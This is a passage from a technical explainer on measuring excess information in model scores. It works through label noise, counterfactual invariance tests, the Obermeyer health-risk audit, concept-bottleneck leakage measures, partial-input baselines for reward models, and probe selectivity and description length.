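Excess information is not always a mistake. Suppose a scorer using only the X-ray would be right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to fever. When the X-ray and fever disagree, fever is more likely to be correct, so the most accurate yes-or-no score is yes exactly when the patient has a fever, whatever the X-ray shows. That score has 0.72 bits of excess. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. The score would give no new information to a doctor who has already taken the patient's temperature and wants to know what the X-ray adds.

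Real scores are rarely binary, and estimating the excess information in them takes more care. Measures of leakage, the excess information in a concept score, build on the same quantity.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

The formula uses the true target, but an overseer usually has only recorded labels, and some of those are wrong. Suppose 10% of the recorded diagnoses are wrong at random. Fever then matches the recorded diagnosis in

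0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

of cases, so someone who knows the recorded diagnosis is still uncertain about fever by H(0.26) = 0.827 bits. A perfect score gives the true diagnosis, which reduces this to 0.722 bits. The perfect score therefore seems to have an excess of about 0.10 bits. It looks faulty because it is right in cases where the label is wrong, and in those cases the true diagnosis helps to predict fever.

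An overseer who knows the error rate can allow for this by comparing the measured excess with the 0.10 bits that a perfect score would show. Carefully rechecking a sample of labels is better, because it also shows whether the errors depend on the attribute.

Errors that do depend on the attribute can be worse, because they hide excess information. Suppose that when fever and the true diagnosis disagree, the doctors who record the diagnoses go by the fever half the time, and that 10% of the labels are again wrong. A scorer that reproduces these labels exactly shows an excess of zero, since its score adds no information beyond the label. Measured against the true diagnosis, its excess is 0.27 bits. A perfect score shows an apparent excess of 0.02 bits, so the biased scorer would do better in the audit than the perfect one.

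Cronbach and Meehl warned about relying on such labels. In one of their examples, a psychologist checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test uses dot counting, which may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so a disagreement between the test and the rating doesn't show which is wrong.

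Preference labels can depend on side attributes too. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that read only the surface form of two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Some of that agreement may be legitimate, since better answers can also look different. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, tried to control for length by ensuring that preferred answers were no longer than the rejected ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs, so a scorer biased towards short answers would do better than chance.

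### When to condition on the target

Even with perfect labels, comparing cases that have the same target value is sometimes the wrong test. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when it is right. They start from what an overseer often wants, which is a score that would stay the same if only the side attribute changed. Let X(a) be the input as it would have been if the attribute had taken the value a. A scorer f is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if

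f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this condition directly. Rewriting experiments approximate the missing versions. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that an invariant score must show in ordinary data, which depend on how the data came about:

- **The target causes the input.** A film reviewer's opinion shapes the text of the review, and so does the film's genre. Among reviews with the same star rating, an invariant score is unrelated to genre, so the test is I(S; A | Y) = 0.
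- **The input causes the target, and a common cause links the target to the attribute.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it. People who review books may be more upbeat, and people who buy books may be more generous with votes. An invariant score is unrelated to upbeat language across all reviews, so the test is I(S; A) = 0, without conditioning.
- **The input causes the target, and selection links the target to the attribute.** A website might keep only reviews that are upbeat or helpful, which would create a relation between the two. Here the overseer should condition on the target again, provided that the link is purely spurious. This means that, once we know the attribute, the parts of the input it does not affect are enough to predict the target.

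A small example shows how conditioning can mislead in the case with a common cause. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. All the reviews about books are upbeat, and no others are. A review is helpful if it is detailed or about a book. A scorer that responds only to detail is invariant to upbeat language, and its score carries no information about it. But a helpful review with a low score must be about a book, so it must be upbeat. Conditioning on helpfulness therefore gives this scorer an apparent excess of 0.19 bits.

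Leaving out the conditioning when it is needed also misleads. The perfect pneumonia score carries 0.28 bits of information about fever, so it would fail a test that required the two to be unrelated.

Veitch and colleagues checked these results by training text classifiers with a penalty for failing one test or the other. In one experiment, they planted a meaningless marker in clothing reviews and trained classifiers to predict each review's rating, a case where the target causes the input. When the penalty compared reviews with the same rating, switching the marker changed the predicted label for as few as 1.4% of reviews. The lowest rate with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and achieving strong invariance that way reduced accuracy much more.

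Experiments on natural reviews used positive or negative sentiment as the side attribute and swapped positive and negative adjectives. When the classifier predicted whether the product was clothing, the unconditional penalty made it more sensitive to the swaps than no penalty did. The unconditional penalty was the right one for predicting helpfulness votes, and there it reduced the sensitivity.

The overseer therefore has to know how people produced the labels before choosing a test. Preference data resemble the helpfulness votes, because raters read chatbot replies before choosing between them. Data for a truth probe may resemble the film reviews, if the developers decided whether each statement would be true or false before writing it.

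Some data fit none of these cases. Veitch and colleagues assume that the parts of an input unaffected by the attribute are also statistically unrelated to it. This assumption fails if skilled writers produce replies that are both better and longer. A score that responded only to quality would then correlate with length, and the unconditional test would wrongly flag it.

An attribute can also affect the target through the text, as when enthusiasm leads a reviewer to write in more detail and the detail helps readers. An invariant score cannot depend on this detail, even if the detail would be useful everywhere. The overseer may decide that the score should depend on it, and should then say so in the statement.

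Passing the right test does not establish invariance. The test concerns whole groups of inputs, so a score that rises with the attribute on some inputs and falls on others can pass. The test also can't show how the score responds to attribute values that don't appear in the data.

### A health-risk score trained on cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a commercial score whose main fault was its label. American health systems used the score to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health needs. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, although the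 intended target was health need.

Obermeyer and colleagues grouped 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients by score and compared how ill they were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Because counts of diagnoses could reflect unequal access to doctors, they also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in illness closed. This raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

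I(S; A | Y) compares scores across groups at equal illness. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared illness across groups at equal scores, because this fits how hospitals use the score. Patients with the same score get the same offer, so they should be about equally ill. A score that passes this test is calibrated across groups.

The two comparisons can disagree. The pneumonia scorer with random errors has no excess information about fever, but among the patients it marks as positive, 94% of those with a fever have pneumonia, compared with 50% of those without a fever. This gap arises because pneumonia is more common among people with a fever. Random error could produce a similar gap in the health score, since Black patients in the sample had more chronic conditions on average than White patients (1.90 compared with 1.20).

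The cost data show that random error was not the whole explanation. Black and White patients with equal scores later had roughly equal costs, about $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But at equal numbers of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients. The score predicted cost well, but cost understated how ill Black patients were, so an audit that used cost as the target would have found almost nothing wrong.

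Calibration is the right test in some settings. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) matches three tests to three sources of bias in the data. When the bias comes from measurement error, a counterfactually fair score has no relation to the protected attribute. When it comes from selection on the label, a counterfactually fair score has no relation to the attribute among cases with the same label. When it comes from selection on the inputs, a counterfactually fair score is calibrated.

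Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new scorers on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% for the scorer trained on total cost, 21.0% for the one trained on avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for the one trained on active chronic conditions. The scorer trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the scorer trained on total cost.

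The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to replace cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the training method.

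## Measuring excess information in the score itself

Obermeyer and colleagues audited the health-risk score using only the algorithm's scores and the patients' records. Other audits can work the same way if each input has a recorded target and side attribute. Researchers have developed this kind of measurement furthest for concept bottleneck models, because their training data usually include the true value of every concept as well as the final answer.

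In these models, a concept scorer g turns each input x into concept scores, and a head f predicts the answer from those scores. A person can correct a wrong concept score and rerun the head, which researchers call an intervention.

The target of each concept score is its concept. The final answer is a side attribute, but the score is expected to correlate with it because the concepts are used to predict the answer. Leakage is the score's excess information about the answer or about other concepts.

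### How the answer gets into a concept score

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train these models. Let c be the true concepts, y the true answer, L_c the error on the concepts and L_y the error on the answer.

- **Independent training** fits g by minimising L_c(g(x), c) and fits f by minimising L_y(f(c), y). The head learns from true concepts and never sees a predicted score.
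- **Sequential training** fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's scores by minimising L_y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y). The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary classifier.

In joint training, errors in the answer also change g, so training favours any concept score that helps the head predict the answer. A score between 0 and 1 can help by encoding the answer in its decimal places.

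Suppose the only concept is webbed feet, which appear in half the photos. The question is whether the bird is a seabird, and the answer matches the concept in 80% of photos.

| Webbed feet? | Seabird? | Share of photos | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 0.92 |
| Yes | No | 10% | 0.88 |
| No | Yes | 10% | 0.12 |
| No | No | 40% | 0.08 |

Rounded to 0 or 1, the score is right about webbed feet every time. But a head that can tell the score's four values apart will get every answer right, while the concept alone allows only 80% accuracy. The true concept carries 0.28 bits about the answer and the score carries 1 bit, so the excess is 0.72 bits.

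This leak barely raises the concept error. If that error is the usual −ln of the probability given to the truth, using 0.88 and 0.12 in place of 0.92 and 0.08 for a fifth of the photos raises the average by 0.2 × (0.128 − 0.083) = 0.009, while the error on the answer falls by 0.50. The leak therefore lowers the joint training loss unless λ is above about 56, and moving the values closer together would raise the concept error even less. In experiments, Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Above a λ of about 10, models often learned the answer badly or began to leak more.

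The leak also spoils interventions. When a person confirms that a bird has webbed feet, the score changes from 0.88 to 1, which removes the extra information in the decimals. If people did this for every photo, the head could be right at most 80% of the time.

### Measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues define concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

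where ĉᵢ is the score, cᵢ the true concept and H(y) the uncertainty about the answer. It is the extra share of that uncertainty that the score removes. In the seabird example, it is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

ICL is positive when two scores predict each other better than the true concepts do. For example, wing colour and tail colour go together in real birds, but their scores might go together even more closely. Averaging over concepts gives one CTL and one ICL for the whole model. Since real scores take many values, Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from the distances between nearby data points.

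The researchers tested the measures on three pairs of models trained on synthetic data. The two models in each pair had nearly the same accuracy on concepts and answers. In one pair, both models got every concept and answer right. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model in this pair did as well as a head trained on true concepts, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. The leakage measures identified the worse model in all three pairs.

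Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. An older measure trains small networks to predict each concept from the scores for the others. Its correlation with the loss ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and its value was well above zero even for models built not to leak.

CTL subtracts the information a perfect score would carry, which is the wrong baseline for an inaccurate score, as in the fever example. Suppose the score for webbed feet ignores the feet and copies the seabird answer, with random errors in 20% of photos. It carries 0.28 bits about the answer, the same amount as the true concept, so its CTL is zero. But among birds with the same feet, it still carries 0.18 bits about the answer. The score matches the concept in only 68% of photos, so an auditor who checks accuracy first would notice the problem.

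Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by conditioning on the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage is the excess information defined earlier, with the answer as the side attribute. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's. If the losses are 0.50 and 0.35, the estimated leakage is 0.15.

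In tests on synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, but they depended on the type of classifier. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although the true quantity cannot be negative. This can happen when the second classifier makes poor use of its extra inputs. An auditor should therefore try several classifiers and test them on data with a known leak.

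The LEAK measure, from Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, starts with the concepts that should be least useful. It ranks the true concepts by their correlation with the answer, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, it trains one linear classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ predicted ones. Let gap(ℓ) be how much better the predicted concepts do, measured by F₁, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Then

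LEAK = (average of max(gap(ℓ), 0)) / (1 − average F₁ of the true concepts).

With three concepts, the true values might give F₁ scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the predicted values 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The gaps are 0.30, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.183. Dividing by 1 − 0.667 gives a LEAK of 0.55. Most of this comes from concepts that should be weak predictors of the answer.

Debole and colleagues found leakage even in a model whose concepts were almost perfectly accurate. A standard concept bottleneck model had a LEAK of 0.18 on synthetic images of coloured shapes and 0.41 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. A model that got its concept labels from an AI system instead of people reached 0.92. On CelebA, the predicted concepts predicted gender better than the true ones even when the classifiers used all 39, so the scores must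 have contained information beyond those attributes, such as the style of the photo.

A low LEAK doesn't show that a model has learned its concepts. On the coloured shapes, one model had a LEAK of only 0.06, but its answers were close to random, so its scores had little information to leak.

### An audit of the bird benchmark

Most research on concept bottleneck models uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the models' accuracy the concepts can explain. They trained classifiers to name the species from the concepts human annotators had marked in each photo. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while published concept bottleneck models often exceed 70%.

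This isn't a strict limit, because one person annotated each photo and made mistakes, and a graded score can capture differences that a yes-or-no label can't. But the gap is large enough to need explaining.

The usual labels are part of the explanation. To reduce noise, researchers commonly give every photo of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. These species labels agree with the annotators' judgements of individual photos only about 82% of the time. For example, a photo may be labelled as showing grey legs when the legs are out of view. The models in the audit matched the species labels about 95% of the time, which they could do only by inferring concepts that weren't visible, probably by recognising the species.

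The conditional measure of leakage also fails with species labels. Each species has its own combination of labels, so the labels c already determine the species y. That makes H(y | c) = 0, and no score can add information about y. An auditor has to measure against the annotations for individual photos instead.

Saralajew and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy with that of probes, which were simple linear classifiers given only the concept scores. The bypass gap is the difference in accuracy between the model and the probe, and it suggests how much the model relies on information outside its scores. The encoding gap is the difference in accuracy between probes given exact scores and probes given rounded ones, and it measures how much the decimals contribute.

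They tested a standard, jointly trained model and a concept embedding model, which displays a score for each concept but passes its head a list of numbers for each.

| Model | Labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Per photo | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding | Per photo | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Standard | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
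| Embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

With labels for individual photos, the embedding model has a bypass gap of 15.3 points. A probe on its head's inputs reached 68.6%, so those inputs contain the information missing from the displayed scores. The standard model's gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points are harder to interpret. Its head uses only the concept scores, and Saralajew and colleagues note that the gap may come from differences between how the head and the probe learned.

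With species labels, rounding the scores makes almost no difference, because the pattern of yes and no across the 112 concepts is enough to identify most species. Rounding is therefore not a reliable way to remove leakage.

To find where this information came from, they built variants that computed each concept score from a limited patch of the photo. These variants used species labels and learned the concepts without any training on the answer. When each score could use the whole photo, a probe on the scores identified the species 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and to 16% with 9-pixel patches, so most of the species information had come from outside the local patch. The comparison is not exact, because the smallest patches also made the concepts hard to recognise and changing the patch size meant changing the network.

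Adding joint training to the 33-pixel variant, so that the scores were also trained on the answer, raised the probe's accuracy at predicting species from the scores to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

### Models that bypass their concepts

A score can also be free of leakage because the model doesn't use it. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark of fictional robots whose type depends on known features such as head and foot shape. They trained four kinds of model on a concept list that covered only six of the ten foot shapes, then computed both leakage measures for each.

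| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based model looks best by far, but until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the robot's type directly from the image without using its concept scores. The figures come from a single training run, so small differences between the other models may not mean much.

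Skirzyński and colleagues also used a test that can reveal this kind of bypass. They replaced each model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no judgements, so a score of 0.88 became 1 and 0.12 became 0. This leaves the judgements unchanged, so a model that relied only on them would give the same output.

When the concept labels came from an automatic system, accuracy on the robots that received interventions fell by 11.3 points for the standard model and 44.5 points for the energy-based one. With the true concept values instead, it fell by 14.7 and 43.2 points. Most of the loss therefore came from discarding whatever other information the models had been using, not from the corrected values. To run this test, an auditor needs permission to overwrite concept scores but doesn't need to understand the model's internals.

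The same problem appears with real photos. On 25 species from CUB, a model with automatic concept labels had an accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on human annotations. Correcting every concept lowered the first model's accuracy to 44.5% and raised the second's to 70.6%.

### Whether leakage is always a fault

Both sides of the debate over leakage use examples in which the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If the model's aggressiveness score also encodes evidence of spread, a doctor can't see the real reason for a recommendation. Correcting the score might also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumour's aggressiveness.

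*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that incomplete concept lists are normal and that a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. A list is complete when the input adds almost nothing about the answer once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where Y is the answer, X the input and C the concepts. When a list is incomplete, a model needs information from outside it to predict the answer as accurately as the input allows.

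Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to control leakage instead of eliminating it. Suppose each concept's representation splits into a part that an intervention changes and a remainder R. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the remainder contains what the concepts leave out, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- **Localization:** what a concept says about the answer sits in the part that an intervention changes.

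To encourage this, training also penalizes wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. The head then has to work with corrected concepts and can use the remainder for everything else.

The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. With the penalty, a model that had 500 extra, unnamed values alongside its concept scores identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra values. The two models' concept scores were about equally accurate, and correcting the first model's scores improved its answers.

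Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which inputs had the largest weights for each species. With the penalty, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the top five, about as many as two independently trained models share. Without it, they shared only 2.0. This shows that the penalty made the model's use of the named concepts more like the independent model's. However, 500 inputs with small weights can still have a large combined effect, and the accuracy gain of nearly 26 points suggests that they did.

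Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding to interventions when concepts are missing, and that localization is hard to guarantee. The concepts also explain only part of a leaky model's answer, although Espinosa Zarlenga notes that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. Leakage may also help a model learn shortcuts that fail on new data or treat people unfairly. Espinosa Zarlenga considers these concerns legitimate but regards them as general problems of neural networks.

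The disagreement matters less once an overseer decides which number to rely on. Extra information in a separate channel may be worth having if people use only the final answer. But if they rely on a concept score, for example to measure how aggressive a tumour is, that score needs to be free of excess information whatever happens elsewhere in the model. Saralajew and colleagues similarly argue that developers need not remove every leak but should find out where accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

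### Partial-input baselines

Most scorers have no list of concepts to compare against. An auditor can still train a second scorer that sees only the side attribute, or only the part of the input that contains it, and compare its performance with that of the full scorer. The predictors that Chen and colleagues built from the surface form of answers were partial-input baselines of this kind. A simple summary is

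share recovered = (partial accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance).

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, used this method on reward models that judge answers to questions about images. Each training example contained an image, a question and two answers, one of them preferred. They trained full reward models on three preference datasets, then trained text-only versions.

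| Dataset | Full model | Text-only model | Share recovered | Full model, image removed at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95% | 82.5% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99% | 98.8% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% | 96% | 84.3% |

There are two possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50%. The text-only models achieved at least 95% of the full models' advantage over chance, even though the task is supposed to require looking at a picture.

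A strong baseline shows that the data allow a shortcut, but the full scorer might still have learned to use the image. The last column reports a direct test of the full scorer. Removing the images lowered its performance by less than 5 points on every dataset, so it could do nearly as well from the text alone.

The text cues didn't carry over to new data. When Li and colleagues tested each full model on the two datasets it had not trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. In one case, a model trained on POVID scored 47.8%, slightly below chance.

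They then split each unfamiliar test set into pairs the matching text-only model judged correctly and pairs it got wrong. The full model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, as we would expect if both relied on the same cues. Some of the difference may only reflect difficulty, since a pair that is hard for one model is often hard for another. To separate shared cues from difficulty, an auditor could measure how much the full model's accuracy falls on pairs that a differently trained model with access to the images gets wrong.

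Li and colleagues also used the text-only model to improve training. They gave more weight to examples where it failed, which raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

A side attribute can affect a score even when a baseline that uses only that attribute performs poorly. Suppose a scorer prefers long answers on half of all questions and short answers on the other half. A baseline given only the answers' lengths will perform at chance, even though length affects every score. A baseline can also perform poorly because it is too small or has too little data.

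A strong baseline does not always indicate a fault, either. Text alone can reveal that an answer is incoherent or ignores the question, so the auditor needs to estimate how well the text could predict a perfect scorer's preferences.

A baseline may reveal a shortcut without identifying the cue. Li and colleagues suspected length, but after they balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, the text-only models were still highly accurate. Examples from POVID suggested another cause. Its rejected answers were good answers with false details added, and these details often described things the question hadn't asked about. A model could therefore reject an answer as irrelevant without checking whether it matched the picture.

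## Reading side attributes from the scorer's activations

A network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it outputs a single score. A pneumonia score might not help predict which hospital took an X-ray, even though the hospital is easy to identify from the scorer's activations. Outsiders who obtain the activations may therefore learn facts about patients that they couldn't learn from the score. If a developer retrains the scorer, a small change to the final weights could also let the hospital affect the score.

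### Training a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the pneumonia scorer's activations reveal the hospital. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an attribute and a layer. The attribute comes from the written statement of what the score should and should not predict. Early layers stay close to the image and the last layer feeds the score, so it is worth probing several.
2. Collect X-rays from known hospitals, run the scorer on each one and record the activations h. The scorer's own weights stay fixed.
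3. Train a simple classifier to predict the hospital from h. With two hospitals, a linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), the probability that the image came from hospital A.
4. Test the probe on patients who were not in its training data. If the same patient's scans appear in both sets, the probe can succeed by recognising the patient.
5. Compare the result with baselines. If hospital A took 70% of the images, always answering "A" is right 70% of the time.

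Many studies report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a random image from hospital A than to a random image from hospital B. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 regardless of how many images come from each hospital.

The probe is simple for a reason. The network computes its activations from the image, so they can't contain more information about the hospital than the image does. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare this to encryption. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable original, because mutual information ignores the work of breaking the code. They therefore measure only the information that a chosen family of probes, V, can extract:

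I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | h).

Here A is the attribute, H_V(A | h) is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family V can achieve using the activations h, and H_V(A) is the lowest that any probe in V can achieve without them. If V contains only linear probes, a positive result means a linear formula can recover some information about the attribute from the activations.

### Control tasks and selectivity

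A probe with enough capacity can learn a task largely by memorising, and its accuracy is then little evidence of how the network represents the attribute. To measure this memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with which word.

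Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A linear probe was right about 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones:

97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points.

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% accurate on the control task, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It gained 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

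Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe may have relied on word identity there.

A control task has to match whatever the probe might be memorising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this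 control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Someone auditing a reward model could similarly shuffle labels among replies to the same prompt.

Some researchers object to how Hewitt and Liang built their control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, so it doesn't resemble the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed misleading. Its prompting method got 74.5% of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since activations that make words easy to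 identify also make random tags easier to learn.

Low selectivity is therefore best treated as inconclusive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as a sign that we can't tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't show how much data or how large a probe was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and count the bits she needs to send him all the labels.

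In their simpler version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations, probe trained on earlier blocks),

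where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum covers every later label.

For example, 1,000 yes-or-no labels could be split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, these take 97 and 44 bits, for a total of 241. A probe that learns slowly might give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, for a total of 842 bits. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels, but the attribute in the first case is much easier to extract.

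Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe that has two hidden layers:

| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |

On the word layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but description length still favoured the real tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer favoured the random tags in eight, while description length favoured the real tags in all ten. Description length is a good choice for an auditor who doesn't want to defend a particular probe size.

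### Untrained and pretrained networks

Even a selective probe may succeed because of the input and the network's architecture, regardless of what the network learned. An auditor can test this by probing a copy of the network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 97.2% of the tags right on ELMo's first layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. Without that comparison, a reader might have given ELMo's training far too much credit for the first result.

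Description length separated the two more clearly. In a similar comparison on a different set of texts, Voita and Titov needed 192 kbits to send the part-of-speech tags using ELMo's first contextual layer and 294 kbits using a randomised one. Sending the labels for grammatical phrases took 570 and 1,081 kbits, respectively.

Most reward models start as pretrained language models, so comparing against the pretrained model is equally important. Suppose a probe reads flattery from a reward model's activations with an AUC of 0.90. If it also gets 0.90 on the pretrained model, preference training probably didn't add that information. If it gets 0.70, preference training has made flattery easier to read. The comparison doesn't show whether flattery affects the score, and information inherited from pretraining can do as much harm as information added by preference training.

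### What the activations add to a baseline

Researchers often subtract a baseline's accuracy from the probe's, which can mislead when the two use different information. Suppose a baseline predicts an attribute with 90% accuracy, a probe on the activations alone reaches 60%, and a probe on both reaches 99%. The difference between the first two is −30 points, which makes the activations look useless, even though adding them to the baseline cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%.

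Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues solve this with conditional probing. Like Makonnen and colleagues' estimate of leakage, it compares a probe trained on the baseline B with one trained on the baseline and activations together:

I_V(h → A | B) = H_V(A | B) − H_V(A | B, h).

Their experiments used each network's word layer as the baseline. In RoBERTa, a later language model, ordinary probes suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word layer faded, while the information that came from context persisted.

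With the target Y as the baseline, the same formula measures the excess information in the activations, as far as the chosen probes can extract it. An auditor can add the score S as a middle step:

| Probe's inputs | Uncertainty left about the hospital |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.97 bits |
| Diagnosis and score | 0.90 bits |
| Diagnosis, score and activations | 0.40 bits |

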